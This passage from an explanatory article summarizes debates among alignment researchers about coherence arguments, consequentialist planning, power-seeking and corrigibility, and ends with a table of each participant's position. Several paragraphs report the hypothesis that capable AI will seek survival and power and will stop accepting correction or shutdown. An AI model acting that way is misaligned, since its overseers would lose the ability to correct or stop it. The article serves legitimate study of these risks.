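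Yudkowsky used the same robot example as Shah, but to show how little an agent can do if it doesn't prefer some outcomes to others. His reply doesn't dispute Shah's logical point, but it is a fair answer to anyone who hopes such a machine could do difficult work.

Ngo then described a planner that works out how to reach goals only in hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that someone could in principle build it and that it might be noticeably less dangerous. But he argued that if somebody gave it the real world as its hypothetical, it would become the dangerous kind of planner without any internal change.

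### What does the theory predict?

In a conversation later that month, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about how far to trust this picture. Yudkowsky's early writing had emphasized recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own abilities, but deep learning then produced powerful systems without it. Ngo worried that consequentialism, like recursive self-improvement, was an elegant abstraction that would matter less than expected. Yudkowsky answered that his arguments about self-improvement could still hold for sufficiently capable AI, and that other things had happened first.

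Ngo wanted to see successful predictions. Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution shaped people to run around the savanna, yet the Apollo program took them to the moon. He inferred that the pattern behind their success must be simple, because a simple pattern can work far outside the conditions that produced it. Ngo replied that people easily overestimate how well a theory fits facts they already know. Yudkowsky's other examples were just as familiar: people want some things more than others, and they look for ways around regulations that stop them from making money.

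He did make one prediction about AI. If people train a large network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to give different weights to different aspects of outcomes and to different possible futures. It will then roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. This is at least partly testable. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable language models have more orderly preferences, which fits the part about outcomes, but they mostly studied stated choices and not how models divide scarce resources.

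The record of a November discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky includes some of the public debate that followed, in which Yudkowsky said Ngo was holding the theory to the wrong standard. Newton's theory of gravity let astronomers predict Neptune's existence, he said, but people judge calculus by whether it describes how the planets move, not by whether it has made such a discovery. Ngo answered that everyone knows exactly how to apply calculus to planets, but he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism was precise enough to predict anything. Surprising predictions would have helped him distinguish it from a suggestive metaphor.

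Wentworth thought that coherence should yield predictions about bacteria, and he made one. Bacteria can often turn one resource into another and back, and he predicted that they would suppress one of the two pathways rather than waste energy converting back and forth, which would be the chemical equivalent of a money pump. He hadn't seen any experiments on this. Another participant objected that Wentworth had given no way to show the theory wrong, because he would treat a failed prediction as a discovery about the organism.

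In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI could do science without pursuing goals. Ngo suggested that scientists might have to choose and test hypotheses very deliberately, or they might depend on flashes of insight from pattern recognition that is fairly disconnected from any effect on the world. Yudkowsky said the first picture was true and the second false. He said insights come to people who are already looking in the right sort of place, with intuitions trained by past success and failure. Ngo thought this was probably closer to the truth for human scientists, but he wasn't sure how much of that was because evolution had done so little to prepare them for science.

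Ngo ended the September talks without changing his mind much, though he expected to shift somewhat after thinking them over. When he later went through the steps needed to invent nanotechnology, he found Yudkowsky's position more compelling. The two agreed that a large amount of consequentialism is very dangerous. But Ngo thought AI would probably far surpass humans at understanding the world, and at narrower tasks such as alignment research, before it far surpassed them at seeking power.

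### Shah's summary and Yudkowsky's corrections

Shah wrote a summary of the debate for his newsletter and asked both men to check it. He gave Yudkowsky's argument roughly as follows:

1. People will keep improving AI until it either destroys the world or helps somebody prevent others from destroying it.
2. Either would take plans that forecast consequences and find ways around obstacles. Long lists of shallow rules of thumb are unlikely to be enough.
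3. Developers select AI systems for doing impressive things, and so will eventually select for this kind of planning. That doesn't determine what the plans aim at, and for most goals it is useful to survive and gain power.
4. None of the methods people have suggested seems to avoid this outcome.

Yudkowsky asked Shah not to call this his "main argument", because he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions and would have told someone else different things. Shah had also written that people should expect a catastrophe unless they found a way to constrain the AI's goals. Yudkowsky preferred to say "by default", because he didn't think in those terms and didn't want to dismiss other solutions. He also rejected Shah's statement that narrow AI could plausibly do alignment research better than humans, saying that an AI that can do such powerful work is dangerous however it does it.

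These four steps don't use the VNM theorem or the money pump. The argument is that a powerful AI must plan because the task is difficult, and that people will build one because of what developers select for. Shah's 2018 objection therefore doesn't apply to this version of the argument.

He was in "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger, that plans with a large impact require it, and that people will build AI that produces such plans. He told Ngo that he mainly hoped to aim such reasoning at good ends rather than avoid it. He was more optimistic than Yudkowsky because he saw a real chance of aiming it well enough without much effort. He also thought partial safety measures might prevent a catastrophe until AI was capable enough to help end the danger, and expected some coordination against the riskiest systems.

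Shah and Yudkowsky also discussed whether coherence is compatible with an AI that lets people correct it. Researchers at MIRI had tried and failed to find a utility function that would make an AI accept being switched off without trying to get people to switch it off. Soares compared the tension to valuing two oranges at one apple while valuing one apple at one orange.

Shah brought up an AI that maximizes a utility function that it is unsure of and learns by observing people. While it is unsure, it asks questions and avoids irreversible actions. Everyone agreed that such an AI can be coherent. But Soares pointed out that it stops accepting corrections once it has run for a long time and become powerful, so it offers no protection if its designers made a mistake in how it learns.

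### The positions side by side

| Participant | Does coherence alone imply goals? | Does it exert pressure toward them? | Will advanced AI have them anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | No | Yes, on systems with weak goals; strength unknown (2021) | More likely than he first thought (2019); people will build AI that plans by consequences (2021) |
| Grace | No (2021) | Yes, given some initial goals, but perhaps very weakly (2021) | |
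| Kosoy | No (2019) | | Such agents seem necessary or very desirable for defense, and goals can arise unintended (2019) |
| Ngo | No; unclear what coherence means for real agents (2019) | Doesn't know what the claim means (2021) | Understanding will probably run ahead of power-seeking (2021) |
| Yudkowsky | Almost any kind of mind is possible in principle (2021) | Yes, because training removes waste (2026) | Yes, by default (2021) |
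| Turner | No, but coherence over states is evidence of power-seeking (2021) | Yes, for most preferences over states (2021) | |

Some of these differences come from how the participants used the term "coherence argument". Shah used it for an inference from theorems to goals, and Grace for the step from weak goals to strong ones. Kosoy thought Yudkowsky's version started with an agent that already had goals. Soares said in November 2021 that he regarded expected-utility maximization and simple, useful patterns of optimization as basically the same thing. He objected to people who lumped these together as "coherence" and then refuted only a very narrow version. The quarrel over Shah's title in 2026 was also largely about how the term was used. Shah, Grace and Kosoy accept the same logical point, and nothing Yudkowsky said in the 2021 conversations contradicts it.

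Better terminology wouldn't settle how strong the pressure is on a system with weak goals, which Grace and Shah both left open. It also wouldn't answer Ngo's complaint that nobody knows what it means for a real machine to maximize expected utility. After one of Ngo's conversations with Yudkowsky, Soares described another disagreement about AI itself, over whether some deep, general way of thinking will quickly turn harmless systems into dangerous ones, and whether people can make the world safe before they build AI that thinks this way.

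Shah and Yudkowsky disagree more about what AI will plan for than about whether it will plan. Shah said he wouldn't be hugely shocked if an AI trained on human judgments in safe settings learned the right aim and kept it in dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expected that the AI would still be able to plan in dangerous settings but would no longer be willing to accept correction.
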